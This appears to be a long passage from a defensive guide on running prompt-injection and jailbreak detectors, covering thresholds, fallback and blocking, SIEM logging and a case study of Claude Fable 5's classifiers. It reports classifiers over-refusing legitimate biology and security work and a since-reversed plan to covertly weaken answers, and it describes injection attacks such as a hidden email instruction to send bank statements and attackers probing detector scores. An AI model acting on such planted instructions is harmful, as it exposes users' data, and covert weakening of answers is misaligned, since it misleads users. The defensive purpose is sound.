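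If reviews prevented only 10% of the harm, alerting would never be the cheapest response. Two thresholds are therefore useful when someone can act on the alert in time, but much less useful for a payment that no one can reverse.

Cloudflare's firewall, for example, scores prompts from 1 to 99, with lower scores meaning higher risk, the reverse of most scales. Cloudflare describes 1 to 19 as a high likelihood of injection, 20 to 49 as moderate and 50 to 99 as low. Its example rules block prompts that score below 20 and challenge those below 40. If a customer used both rules, prompts scoring from 20 to 39 would get only the challenge, which adds a step for the sender but doesn't refuse the prompt outright.

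On this scale, raising the threshold flags more prompts. A developer who copied a "block above 80" rule from another detector would block prompts that Cloudflare considers safe. The score also isn't a probability, so a score of 20 doesn't mean an 80% chance of an attack.

Cloudflare advises customers to log prompts that score below 40, read them, and adjust the threshold before they start blocking. They can lower it, to 25 for example, if there are too many false positives, or raise it, to 50 for example, if attacks are getting through. Attacks that score 40 or higher won't appear in that log, so the team should also read a sample of prompts in that range.

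Combining the score with other evidence can improve precision. One of Cloudflare's rules blocks a prompt only if it scores below 30 and the sender is probably a bot. Suppose the detector in the first example flags 70 attacks and 999 harmless requests, and bots sent 60% of those attacks but only 5% of the harmless requests. Blocking only the flagged requests that came from bots would stop 42 attacks and cause 50 false alarms, which raises precision from 6.5% to 46% but lowers the TPR from 70% to 42%.

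## Choosing between blocking, rerouting, asking and alerting

A threshold determines which items a detector flags, but the operator still has to choose what happens to them. Suppose the email with the hidden line about bank statements gets a calibrated score of 0.7. That is too high to ignore, but there is still a 30% chance that the email is harmless. Refusing Priya's whole request would protect the statements, but milder responses could also protect them while letting the rest of her task continue.

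### Six responses to a flag

The simplest response is for the application to block the request and tell the user. This suits a jailbreak, where the request itself is the problem. In an injection, blocking usually hurts the victim, because the user asked for something harmless and an outsider supplied the attack.

The application can instead remove the suspect text and let the agent continue. A detector that scores a document in windows shows roughly where the suspect passage is. But cutting out one sentence may leave part of the attack behind, so withholding the whole email is safer. The application should leave a note in the email's place and tell Priya that the summary covers 19 of the 20 emails. Otherwise she could miss a genuine invoice.

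Asking the user works only if the question is specific enough for her to judge the action, such as "Send three bank statements to an address you have never written to?" rather than "Allow this action?" Ordinary code should build the question from the arguments of the tool call, because an agent that has followed a hostile instruction may describe the action misleadingly. The application should also ask rarely, since someone who approves 30 harmless actions a day will probably approve the next one without reading it. Asking doesn't help against a jailbreak, because the user who answers is the attacker.

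A fourth option is to disable the risky tools for the rest of the session. Priya's agent could still read invoices and draft replies, but it could no longer send, delete or pay. She would have to send the drafts herself, so a false alarm would mean a few extra clicks for her. The tools should stay disabled while the suspicious email remains in the agent's context or saved notes.

Fallback means sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. It makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities, such as finding software flaws. It is a poor defence against injection, because the weaker model would have the same tools and might be easier to redirect. Smaller models were easier to redirect in the trials by Khodayari and colleagues.

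Finally, the system can let the request continue and alert an analyst. This suits weak evidence and actions that someone can undo.

The less a response costs when the detector is wrong, the lower its threshold can be. Suppose wrongly refusing a question costs $10, and a weaker model's answer costs a harmless user $1 in lost quality. A successful attack costs $1,000 if the strong model answers and $100 if the weaker one does. If p is the probability that the request is an attack, the average costs are:

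- Answer normally: p × $1,000
- Fall back: (1 − p) × $1 + p × $100
- Refuse: (1 − p) × $10

Falling back to a weaker model has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.1% and 8%, and refusing has the lowest above that. Without the fallback, the operator would start refusing at about 1%. Fallback spares many harmless users a refusal, but it gives a weaker answer to some requests that would otherwise have been answered normally.

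### Matching the response to the possible harm

The table suggests a response for each combination of the detector's confidence and the harm that the next step could do.

| Detector's confidence | Summary for the user | Change that is easy to undo, such as a calendar entry | Payment, deletion or sending files outside | Answer that requires dangerous expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Allow | Allow | Apply the usual approval rule | Answer |
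| Medium | Allow and alert | Allow and alert | Withdraw the tool or ask the user, and alert | Fall back to a weaker model |
| High | Withhold the suspect text and continue | Withhold the suspect text and withdraw risky tools | Block the action, stop the agent and alert at once | Refuse and alert |

The application should consult the table before every action, because the potential harm can change while the score stays the same. If 0.7 counts as medium confidence, Priya's agent can summarise the suspicious email but can't forward bank statements without her approval. The application therefore has to keep the flag on the session after the agent moves on to other emails.

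Payments and other serious actions need an approval rule even when the detector finds nothing, as the earlier payment example showed.

### When the detector returns no verdict

A detector can time out, crash or return something unusable, such as a paragraph of advice from a judge that should have answered yes or no. When this happens, a system fails open if it lets the request through and fails closed if it stops it.

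Failing open keeps the service running without protection when the detector fails, so anyone who can make the detector fail can get past it. Failing closed means the service refuses all requests until the detector recovers. A service that receives 100,000 evenly spread requests a day would refuse about 700 of them during a ten-minute detector outage.

When the main detector fails, the application's response should depend on the action. A summary can usually proceed unchecked (fail open), while a payment should be blocked (fail closed). In between, the application could retry the check, then use a simpler detector that runs on the same machine. It could also withdraw risky tools until the main detector recovers, or hold payments for a person to approve.

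A short timeout can cause many of these failures by itself. In OpenAI's tests, the default Guardrails judge took longer than 2.6 seconds on 5% of checks, so a timeout of that length would make the same share fail on an ordinary day. If each task needed 20 checks and the delays were independent, 64% of tasks would have at least one failure. Setting the timeout at the 99.9th percentile of check times would reduce that to 2%.

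The log should record a missing verdict as missing. If the software stores a score of 0 whenever a check fails, an outage will look like a day with few attacks. A team should also rehearse failures on a test copy, by switching off the detector and by sending back a malformed verdict, to confirm that each tool responds as planned.

### What to tell a blocked user

A useful notice tells the user that a safety check stopped the request, gives the general reason, offers a next step and includes a reference number for an appeal. It leaves out the score, the threshold and the words or rule that caused the flag. An attacker who received a score could change the prompt slightly and check whether the score fell. A plain refusal reveals only that the prompt crossed the threshold. An attacker can still learn from repeated attempts, so the service should limit them and alert an analyst to a run of similar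 refusals.

In a prompt injection, the victim and the attacker are usually different people, so the application can tell the victim more than it could tell a user attempting a jailbreak. If the agent withholds an email, the user should learn which email it was, who sent it and what it instructed the agent to do. The sender should get no bounce message or automatic reply.

When Anthropic's apps move a flagged request to another model, they show a notice and label the answer with that model's name. The API, which developers use to connect their own software to the model, blocks a flagged request by default and returns a reason with a category, according to the system card for Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Developers can opt in to fallback to another model instead. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that a blocked request returns code 200, which on the web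 normally means success. An application that checks only this code could treat a refusal as a finished answer, so it must also read the stop reason.

Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. When a classifier stops a request before the model has produced any output, the customer still pays if the category is biology, distillation (using one model's output to train another) or the development of advanced language models. Anthropic chose these categories because they had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. The charge makes repeated probing more expensive, but harmless users also pay when the classifier blocks their requests in these categories by mistake.

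Appeals need a reviewer who can reverse the decision, and the reversed cases can become hard negatives for the next version of the detector. Many people who are wrongly refused will never appeal, so the share of successful appeals isn't the false positive rate. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks and uses the reports to improve its safeguards. A user who wants an immediate answer can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

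### Introducing a detector in stages

A new detector should start in shadow mode, then send alerts, then block only the highest-scoring items, and later block more widely. The limits below are illustrative, and a team should adjust them to its own costs.

| Stage | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | After a month, analysts have time to read the expected alerts and fewer than 1 check in 1,000 fails | Repair or replace the detector if it misses these targets |
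| Alerts | At most 1 of 50 sampled flags above the planned blocking threshold is false | Analysts leave more than 10% of alerts unread for a day |
| Blocking at the highest scores | For two weeks, blocks stop fewer than 1 harmless task in 1,000 | Blocks stop more than 1 harmless task in 500, or more than 5 of 50 sampled blocks are false |
| Wider blocking | The same limits hold after each small reduction in the threshold | The detector exceeds a limit, in which case the team restores the previous threshold |

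A month in shadow mode should include the busy days at the end of an accounting period. In this mode the agent continues after a flag, so one hostile email may cause a second flag when the agent proposes an action and a third when it writes its answer. Blocking would have stopped the agent at the first flag, so to estimate its effect the team should count flagged tasks rather than individual flags.

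Shadow mode also lets real attacks through. Existing approval rules should stay on throughout, and someone should read the highest-scoring items every day.

The condition for blocking uses the same calculation as the earlier test on harmless items. One false alarm among 50 independently sampled flags gives an upper bound of about 9% on the share of flags that are false alarms, so the precision is probably above 90%. If the detector produces only two such flags a week, collecting 50 will take about six months, so the team could rely on the count of harmless tasks instead.

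The team can first turn on blocking for a random 5% of users and compare their completed tasks and support requests with everyone else's. This also reveals when people give up without complaining. The person on call should be able to switch from blocking back to alerts by changing a setting, without waiting for a software release. The team can run a new version of the detector in shadow mode while the old one continues to block.

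A successful attack may require the team to tighten the detector, more urgently if the attack is more serious. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks of its cyber safeguards. Jailbreaks score higher when they give attackers more new abilities, work on more tasks, are easier to turn into working attacks, or are easier to find. A team could use a similar scale to decide whether to widen blocking the same day or wait for the next regular update.

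### Claude Fable 5 started with broad blocking

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with broad classifiers that it planned to narrow later. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its skill in areas such as cyberattacks. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice.

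Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the biology classifier intentionally blocked almost everything on the subject, because misuse could be catastrophic and a weaker model could still answer. The company estimated that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The earlier cost example supports this reasoning if the weaker model really can do much less harm, since falling back to it can be worthwhile even for requests that are very unlikely to be attacks.

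Biologists soon complained about the safeguards. According to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set them off with standard cancer terminology. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, which retells a Fast Company article, lists complaints involving sheep RNA data, CV editing and shopping lists. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

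Independent testers measured how common the problem was on their own tasks, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the fallback rate was about 35%. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures.

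These tests contain far more difficult science than ordinary traffic does, so the rates don't apply to most users, but they do describe what specialists could expect. Anthropic still tells users in its help pages to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, although Fable 5 can assist with routine security tasks.

### Under 5% of sessions and 0.05% of queries

Two other reported figures are much lower. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, and it counts once no matter how many fallbacks it has. Developments Today reports a company figure of about 0.05% of queries, which would count individual requests.

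Both could be true. If every session had 20 queries, fallbacks on 0.05% of queries would affect at most 1% of sessions. But the 0.05% figure doesn't appear in Anthropic's launch announcement, and it matches the share of traffic that Anthropic's CBRN detector flagged in December 2025, so someone may have confused the two. The figure for sessions is better documented, although it comes from Anthropic's own early data.

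Like the CBRN flag rate, neither figure is an FPR. Both are also averages over all users, so a virologist might encounter a fallback in every session even if a lawyer never does.

### Why Anthropic suspended the model

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June because of the US government's export-control order on foreign nationals' access, not because of the false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also attributes the suspension to the order in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

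The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, though it says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

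The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but the announcement doesn't include a figure for the increase.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin catches more attacks, and it also means that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material that is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic classes the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as limited successes of this kind.

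In July, the company also published the four categories that it trains the cyber classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
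| Benign use | Debugging; log analysis; incident response | Allow |

Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission, so their requests can look the same as a criminal's. A better classifier can help a programmer whose debugging request triggers a fallback, but penetration testers need a way to prove who they are and what they have permission to test.

Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except for some vulnerability discovery, which Fable 5.1 allows.

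### The August update for biology

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. The company had consulted experts, rewritten the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier on new examples.

The update mostly helps people with everyday questions, such as patients trying to understand lab results, as well as students and clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to another model, which is now Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, so the update does little for many of the biologists who most wanted the stronger model.

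The 85% figure also doesn't measure how well the new classifier catches misuse. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no detection rates from before and after the change. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from distinguishing requests better and how much from allowing more of them.

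### Fallbacks caused by text the user didn't write

Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results, saved memory and content from connected services. A passage on toxicology in a file can therefore trigger a fallback even when the user's question is innocent.

After a switch, the conversation also stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. If the original request is still in the conversation, the next message may trigger another fallback. Anthropic advises users to edit the earlier message before trying again, but that may not help if a search result triggered the fallback.

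A notice should therefore name the source of the problem, such as a particular file, without revealing which words the classifier reacted to. The user could then remove the file and continue. If the text came from an outsider, naming the source would also help the security team find out who sent it.

### Weakening answers without telling the user

Fable 5 originally had another safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed in a paragraph of its 319-page system card. When a request concerned the development of advanced language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make it less effective without notifying the user. Willison (2026) quoted the original passage, which lists changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and fine-tuning a small part of the model as possible methods. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from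 fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported that researchers and policy experts objected to the hidden restriction. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

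Anthropic gave different reasons for restricting the requests and for hiding the restriction. In the system card, it said it was concerned about speeding up other developers that might lack adequate safeguards. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic later said it also wanted to protect the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs on them. Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It argued that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time to achieve, while a hidden one could be narrower and cause very few false positives.

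Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The change record in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms the new design. The restriction remains, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it.

The concern about probing is a good reason to leave the score out of a notice, but a company can still disclose that a detector has acted without revealing how it works. If the company secretly weakens the code it gives a researcher instead of refusing, the researcher won't know to use another tool and may build on the code, waste weeks looking for the fault, or publish a misleading comparison of models.

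### Access for vetted professionals

A vetting programme gives the operator evidence that a prompt can't provide, such as an applicant's employer and the purpose of the work. Anthropic runs several such programmes. Through Project Glasswing, it gives selected defenders of important software access to Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, security professionals with a legitimate defensive purpose can also apply to its Cyber Verification Program. Organisations already using Opus 4.8 through that programme can use Opus 5 with fewer cyber restrictions, but the programme doesn't yet include Opus 5.5.

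The Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research, with safeguards that permit more biology work. For other users of Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic considers signals of how trustworthy an account is, which could reduce false positives without requiring a formal application.

The public version of OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, refuses advanced cyber requests, according to the company's September 2026 announcement, whereas Fable 5 can pass them to Opus 4.8. OpenAI initially limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and plans to widen access, with less restrictive safeguards, through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic also blocks some requests without falling back to another model, including attempts to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 or 5.5.

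A security tester on a deadline may find a weaker answer more useful than a refusal. But Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may block the request too, so falling back to it doesn't replace vetted access.

Vetting should also change how an operator interprets flags. If vetted users attack less often, a larger share of the flags on their requests will be false, so an alert may be a better response than a block.

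Vetting a user can justify relaxing jailbreak checks, but not injection checks. A vetted researcher's agent can open a hostile document as easily as anyone else's, and an attacker who redirects the agent or steals the account gains the researcher's extra abilities. The operator should therefore keep checking tool outputs and proposed actions on vetted accounts, and be able to suspend their special access quickly.

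## Sending detections to a SIEM

If a detector stops the email with the hidden line, Priya's bank statements are safe, but the sender may have emailed her colleagues too. The detector scores one item at a time, so it can't show whether that happened. An analyst can search the SIEM for other copies.

A blocked attempt may also be the first sign of a stolen account. If Priya's account sends a dozen jailbreak prompts at three in the morning, someone else may be using it. Blocking an instruction planted in a shared file doesn't remove the file, and the next agent to open it may have no detector. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by a US non-profit, warns that planted prompts can persist for a long time and affect several users and AI tools.

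### One record for each flag

The application should send the SIEM one record for every flag, whether or not it blocked anything. This example describes the email to Priya, which scored 0.70.

| Field | Example | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | To put events from different systems in order |
| User | u-2041 (Priya) | To find other events on the account |
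| Agent | invoice-agent, version 3.2 | To find out which tools it had |
| Session | s-8813 | To connect the flag to what the agent did next |
| Source of the text | Tool output: email m-5520, external sender | To find the sender and other copies |
| Detector | injection-encoder, version 2.1 | To compare like with like after an update |
| Score | 0.70 | To judge how strong the evidence was |
| Thresholds | Alert at 0.40, block at 0.90 | To explain the decision after the settings change |
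| Action taken | Summary allowed, sending tools disabled, alert sent | To know what protection was in place |
| Tool call | read_email, completed | To work out what the attack could have reached |
| Content | A hash, and a link to an excerpt stored elsewhere | To match copies and check for a false alarm |

The record must identify both the user and the agent because many agents share one service account. If the agent later proposes to forward the statements, the application writes a second record with the same session number, the recipient's address and a note that the call didn't run.

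A hash is a fixed-length string that software calculates from a text. Identical texts have identical hashes, so an analyst can find every copy of an email without reading them. Changing one character changes the hash, so the application should first normalise the text and remove parts that vary between recipients, such as the greeting. It should also include a secret key in the calculation. Otherwise, anyone with access to the log could guess a short message, calculate its hash and check for a match.

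### Fitting the record to shared formats

If each product used its own field names, someone would have to write a translator for each one. Two open standards reduce this work. OpenTelemetry defines how programs report their own operations, and the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) defines a common format for security events.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to agents, conversations and tool calls, but marks them as still in development. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the generative AI conventions moved to their own repository in June and had no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry's notice on the old page, *Moved*, confirms the move. Developers should pin the version they use and test new versions before updating, because a renamed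 field could silently break a SIEM rule.

AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that OCSF version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a profile (an optional set of fields) called ai_operation. Version 1.9.0 was in development in May.

The table shows one way to fit the record to both standards.

| Record | OpenTelemetry | OCSF |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | gen_ai.agent.id, gen_ai.agent.version | message_context, in a linked activity event |
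| Session | gen_ai.conversation.id | message_context, in the linked event |
| Source of the text | gen_ai.data_source.id for the mailbox, custom field for the email | Evidence attached to the finding |
| Score | gen_ai.evaluation.result | Detection Finding |
| Thresholds | Custom field | Custom field |
| Action taken | Custom field | action_id, plus a custom field for details |
| Tool call | An operation named execute_tool | Linked activity event |
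| Content | gen_ai.input.messages, which is off by default | Link to a separate store |
| Attack technique | Custom field | Attack details in finding_info |

A flag fits OCSF's Detection Finding, which is class 2004 in Tenzir's *Detection Finding* documentation. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a reference generated from the 1.9.0 development files, lists the ai_operation profile, which has the new AI fields, for API, datastore and process activity but not for Detection Finding. The application can send an activity event with the model and agent and a separate finding with the verdict, linked by a shared identifier.

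OCSF's action field also loses detail. Query's *Detection Finding* documentation says that most outcomes correspond to either 1 ("Allowed") or 2 ("Denied"). Priya's agent could still write the summary but could no longer send email, so neither value fully describes the outcome.

MITRE's catalogue supplies a third set of labels, for the kind of attack. These identifiers come from ATLAS version 2026.07.

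| Event | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|
| An email contains an instruction for the agent | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection |
| An outsider plants the instruction in a mailbox or shared file | AML.T0093, prompt infiltration via a public-facing application |
| The agent tries to send bank statements to the attacker | AML.T0086, exfiltration via agent tool invocation |
| A user tries to get forbidden content | AML.T0054, jailbreak |
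| Someone uses a stolen access token to reach the agent | AML.T0091.000, application access token |

ATLAS also counts a user's attempt to generate harmful content as direct prompt injection (AML.T0051.000). A team that uses the narrower definition should label such attempts only as jailbreaks, or its count of injections will include them.

The record should include the catalogue's version too. In April 2026, version 19 of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, split its Defense Evasion category in two, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Microsoft's jailbreak alerts listed Defense Evasion in February, and ATLAS still has it. An analyst who searched only for the new names would miss those alerts. ATT&CK version 20, dated 13 October, adds techniques focused on AI, according to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026).

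### How Microsoft turns a verdict into an incident

Microsoft sells every part of the chain, from the detector to the SIEM, so its products show how the parts connect:

1. Prompt Shields flags a prompt and, depending on the settings and its confidence, blocks it or lets it through.
2. Defender for Cloud, which monitors cloud services, raises an alert.
3. The alert goes to Defender XDR, which combines evidence from accounts, devices, email and applications.
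4. Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, stores the alert in a table called SecurityAlert and applies the team's own rules.

Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists separate alert types for jailbreaks that were blocked and those that were only detected. A "detected" alert means that Prompt Shields recognised the attempt but didn't block it, because of the filter settings or low confidence. The model received the prompt, though it may have refused to comply. Both types have medium severity, so sorting by severity won't put the prompts that got through first. The team could write a Sentinel rule that raises the severity of a "detected" alert if the same session then makes a sensitive tool call.

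The other default severities need similar adjustment. Microsoft rates instructions written in invisible characters as high severity and an anomalous tool call as low. Either alert alone could be harmless, but both in one session would be much stronger evidence of an attack. The equivalent alerts for agents in Foundry were still in preview in February.

An alert is more useful if it identifies the person behind the request. *Defender for AI services* (Swift, 2025), a Microsoft workshop guide, describes optional fields for the user's identity, IP address and application, and an option to add a snippet of the prompt. It also provides a notebook that safely triggers jailbreak, phishing and suspicious-client alerts, which a team can use to confirm that a test alert reaches Sentinel with the user's identity attached.

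One attack may cause several alerts. In Microsoft's *Integrate AI Threat Response with Defender XDR*, a compromised agent sets off a Sentinel rule, a Defender for Cloud alert and a third alert about unusual use of access tokens. If Sentinel isn't connected to the Defender portal, analysts may treat these as separate incidents. Connecting them lets the software group the alerts into one incident.

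Microsoft 365 Copilot's activity records in Defender have a field called JailbreakDetected for attacks in a user's prompt, and one called XPIADetected for indirect injection from a SharePoint file. XPIA stands for cross-prompt injection attack, Microsoft's name for indirect injection. When XPIADetected is true, the record includes a reference to the file, so an analyst can find and remove it.

The ready-made Copilot alerts cover attempts from risky users, IP addresses or sessions. If an ordinary employee opens a file containing planted instructions from her usual computer, there may be a record but no alert. The team therefore needs its own rule to search the records for XPIADetected.

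### Following up a leaked credential

In June 2026, Microsoft published a playbook for investigating Copilot and Azure AI activity. Investigators following it first establish who used the system and when (scope), then what it accessed (context), and then how any alerts fit those events (signal). According to TechInformed, the playbook treats a true value in JailbreakDetected as a potential signal of an attack rather than confirmation.

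The playbook also includes a rule that links two events if they occur within one hour: an alert that a credential, such as a password or access key, appeared in a model's answer, and an Azure log entry showing that someone listed a service's access keys or changed a model deployment. If someone lists the keys soon after a credential leaks, an intruder may be using the leaked credential to get further access.

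Administrators also list keys, so an alert and a key listing can coincide by chance. If a company's administrators list keys at random moments, six times in an eight-hour day, the chance of at least one listing in a given hour is 1 − e^(−6/8), or about 53%, so a match would be weak evidence of an attack. If the rule counts only listings of keys for the service behind the alert, and these happen once every ten working days, the chance falls to about 1%.

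An intruder could also fall outside the window by waiting two hours. Under the playbook, investigators should therefore deal with the exposed credential even if they find no matching activity.

### How Google, Amazon and Splunk receive detections

Google's SIEM can import detections in the OCSF format. Google Cloud's *Change log for OCSF* shows that the SIEM gained support for Detection Findings in September 2025 and extended it in November, but only for some objects and fields. A team should send a test event to check that the score, thresholds and document identifier all arrive.

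Amazon also promotes OCSF, and its director of security services led the framework's creation. AWS says versions 1.5 and 1.6 support ATLAS comprehensively. OCSF only defines the format of events, so a company using Bedrock's guardrails still has to send their verdicts to its SIEM.

Splunk's widely used SIEM can collect Copilot's audit logs through an add-on described in the company's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. Splunk also offers an injection detector for AI applications, which returns true or false with a written explanation when it uses a model judge. A true-or-false verdict is easy to search for, but without a score, the team can't work out how many alerts a different threshold would have produced.

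### Two correlation rules

A correlation rule connects events that mean little separately. The first rule looks for someone who keeps trying until an attack works:

*If a detector blocks five different prompts from one account within 30 minutes, and within the next day a flagged prompt from that account gets through or its agent tries to send data to a new destination, open one incident.*

A detector can't report an attack it misses, so the rule needs other evidence that an attack succeeded, such as a flagged prompt that reached the model or an unusual tool call. The analyst should also check recent logins and phone the account's owner, because an intruder may be reading the owner's email.

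The rule counts distinct prompts by hash because a faulty program may resend the same rejected prompt hundreds of times. It will still flag some innocent people, such as an employee writing a course on phishing. Authorised testers will also trigger it, so their accounts need a label, but the SIEM should keep recording their attempts in case someone steals one of those accounts.

The second rule looks for a planted document:

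*If a detector flags the same document in three users' sessions within a week, open one incident about the document.*

Two items count as the same document if they share an identifier or a hash. Copies of one email sent to 50 people have different identifiers but may have the same hash. A shared file keeps its identifier when someone edits it, but its hash changes.

Three flags on the same text are hardly better evidence of an attack than one, because a detector usually gives identical text a similar score. The count mainly reflects how many people the document has reached. A harmless staff handbook could trigger the rule every week because everyone opens it. Once an analyst clears the handbook, the SIEM can suppress further alerts for its hash, but it should alert again if the file changes.

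An attacker who rewords each email can avoid both kinds of match. The emails may still have something in common, such as the address they tell agents to send files to. Recording the arguments of blocked tool calls lets an analyst search for that address.

### How grouping reduces the analysts' work

Reviewing 1,000 flags a day at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, which would occupy 12 analysts if each can spend seven hours a day on reviews. When attacks are rare, most of those flags will be false positives.

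Suppose 400 of the flags come from 20 shared documents, 350 come from 35 accounts, and the other 250 have nothing in common. An analyst can review each document or account as one case, which is listed in the table at ten minutes.

| Kind of case | Flags | Cases | Minutes per case | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 400 | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Account | 350 | 35 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Single flag | 250 | 250 | 5 | 20.8 |
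| Total | 1,000 | 305 | | 30 |

Grouping cuts the work from 83 hours to 30, most of which now goes to single flags. If the application fully blocked 200 of these flags before any tool ran, analysts could read a random 20 of the 200 and all of the other 50. The total would fall to 15 hours, enough work for about two people. But nobody would read the remaining 180 unless a correlation rule later connected them to something else.

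These savings depend on how the flags cluster. If all 1,000 came from different accounts and documents, grouping would save nothing.

The SIEM should group flags by the source of the text, which is the user's account for a jailbreak and the document or its sender for an indirect injection. Users who opened an injected document are possible victims. Grouping injections by user would split one hostile email sent to 50 people into 50 cases.

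Grouping many alerts into one case can also hide an attack. If one account has 39 false alarms and one real attack, an analyst may read the first few alerts and close the case. Each case should therefore show its highest-scoring alert first, along with any flagged text that reached the model.

### How long to keep prompts

Analysts sometimes need the original text to tell an attack from a false alarm. But prompts and emails can contain salaries, medical details, passwords and customer data, and dozens of staff and contractors may have access to a company's SIEM.

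The standards and products mostly leave prompt and response text out of ordinary logs. OpenTelemetry makes recording message content opt-in. TechInformed reports that Copilot's audit logs don't store full prompts or answers, so investigators have to retrieve them through Microsoft's compliance tools. Splunk notes that monitoring full prompts and responses through those tools requires extra Azure capacity and can be expensive.

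Before turning on content capture, Wang advises teams to decide which systems may record text, what to filter out, where the text may go, how long to keep it and who may retrieve it. These decisions depend on local privacy and employment law, so the company's lawyers should review them.

Under one possible policy, the application keeps all text for seven days in a restricted store, excerpts from flagged items for 90 days, and the records, without text, for a year. Keeping all text is less private than keeping only flagged text, but it lets analysts investigate an attack that the detector missed if other evidence of it turns up within the seven days. When they open an incident, they can save the relevant items for longer.

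The longer retention periods help with slow attacks. If an analyst discovers a hostile email in October, they can use its hash to find who received the same message in March, even though the March text has been deleted. Without that text, however, they can't run a new detector on the older emails or check whether an old flag was false.

Every retrieval should require a case number and create its own log entry. The application should also remove passwords and keys from each excerpt before storing it. Otherwise, an alert about a leaked password could expose the password again to everyone with access to the SIEM.

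The store should be separate from the chat application, because someone who steals a user's login may be able to delete evidence in the application. ATLAS lists editing or deleting chat history as an attack technique.

### Attack text and AI assistants that triage alerts

Some security teams use AI agents to sort and investigate alerts. AWS describes an orchestrator whose "child agents" fetch runbooks, gather business context and analyse logs. If one of those agents reads the logged excerpt from Priya's email, it receives the same hostile instruction that her agent did. The log then becomes a new route for indirect prompt injection, and the agent reading it may have access to security records or permission to close alerts.

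AWS argues that OCSF's consistent definitions keep AI from misinterpreting the data. A standard format can prevent confusion over which field holds the sender's address, for example, but a model can still follow a malicious instruction in a correctly named field.

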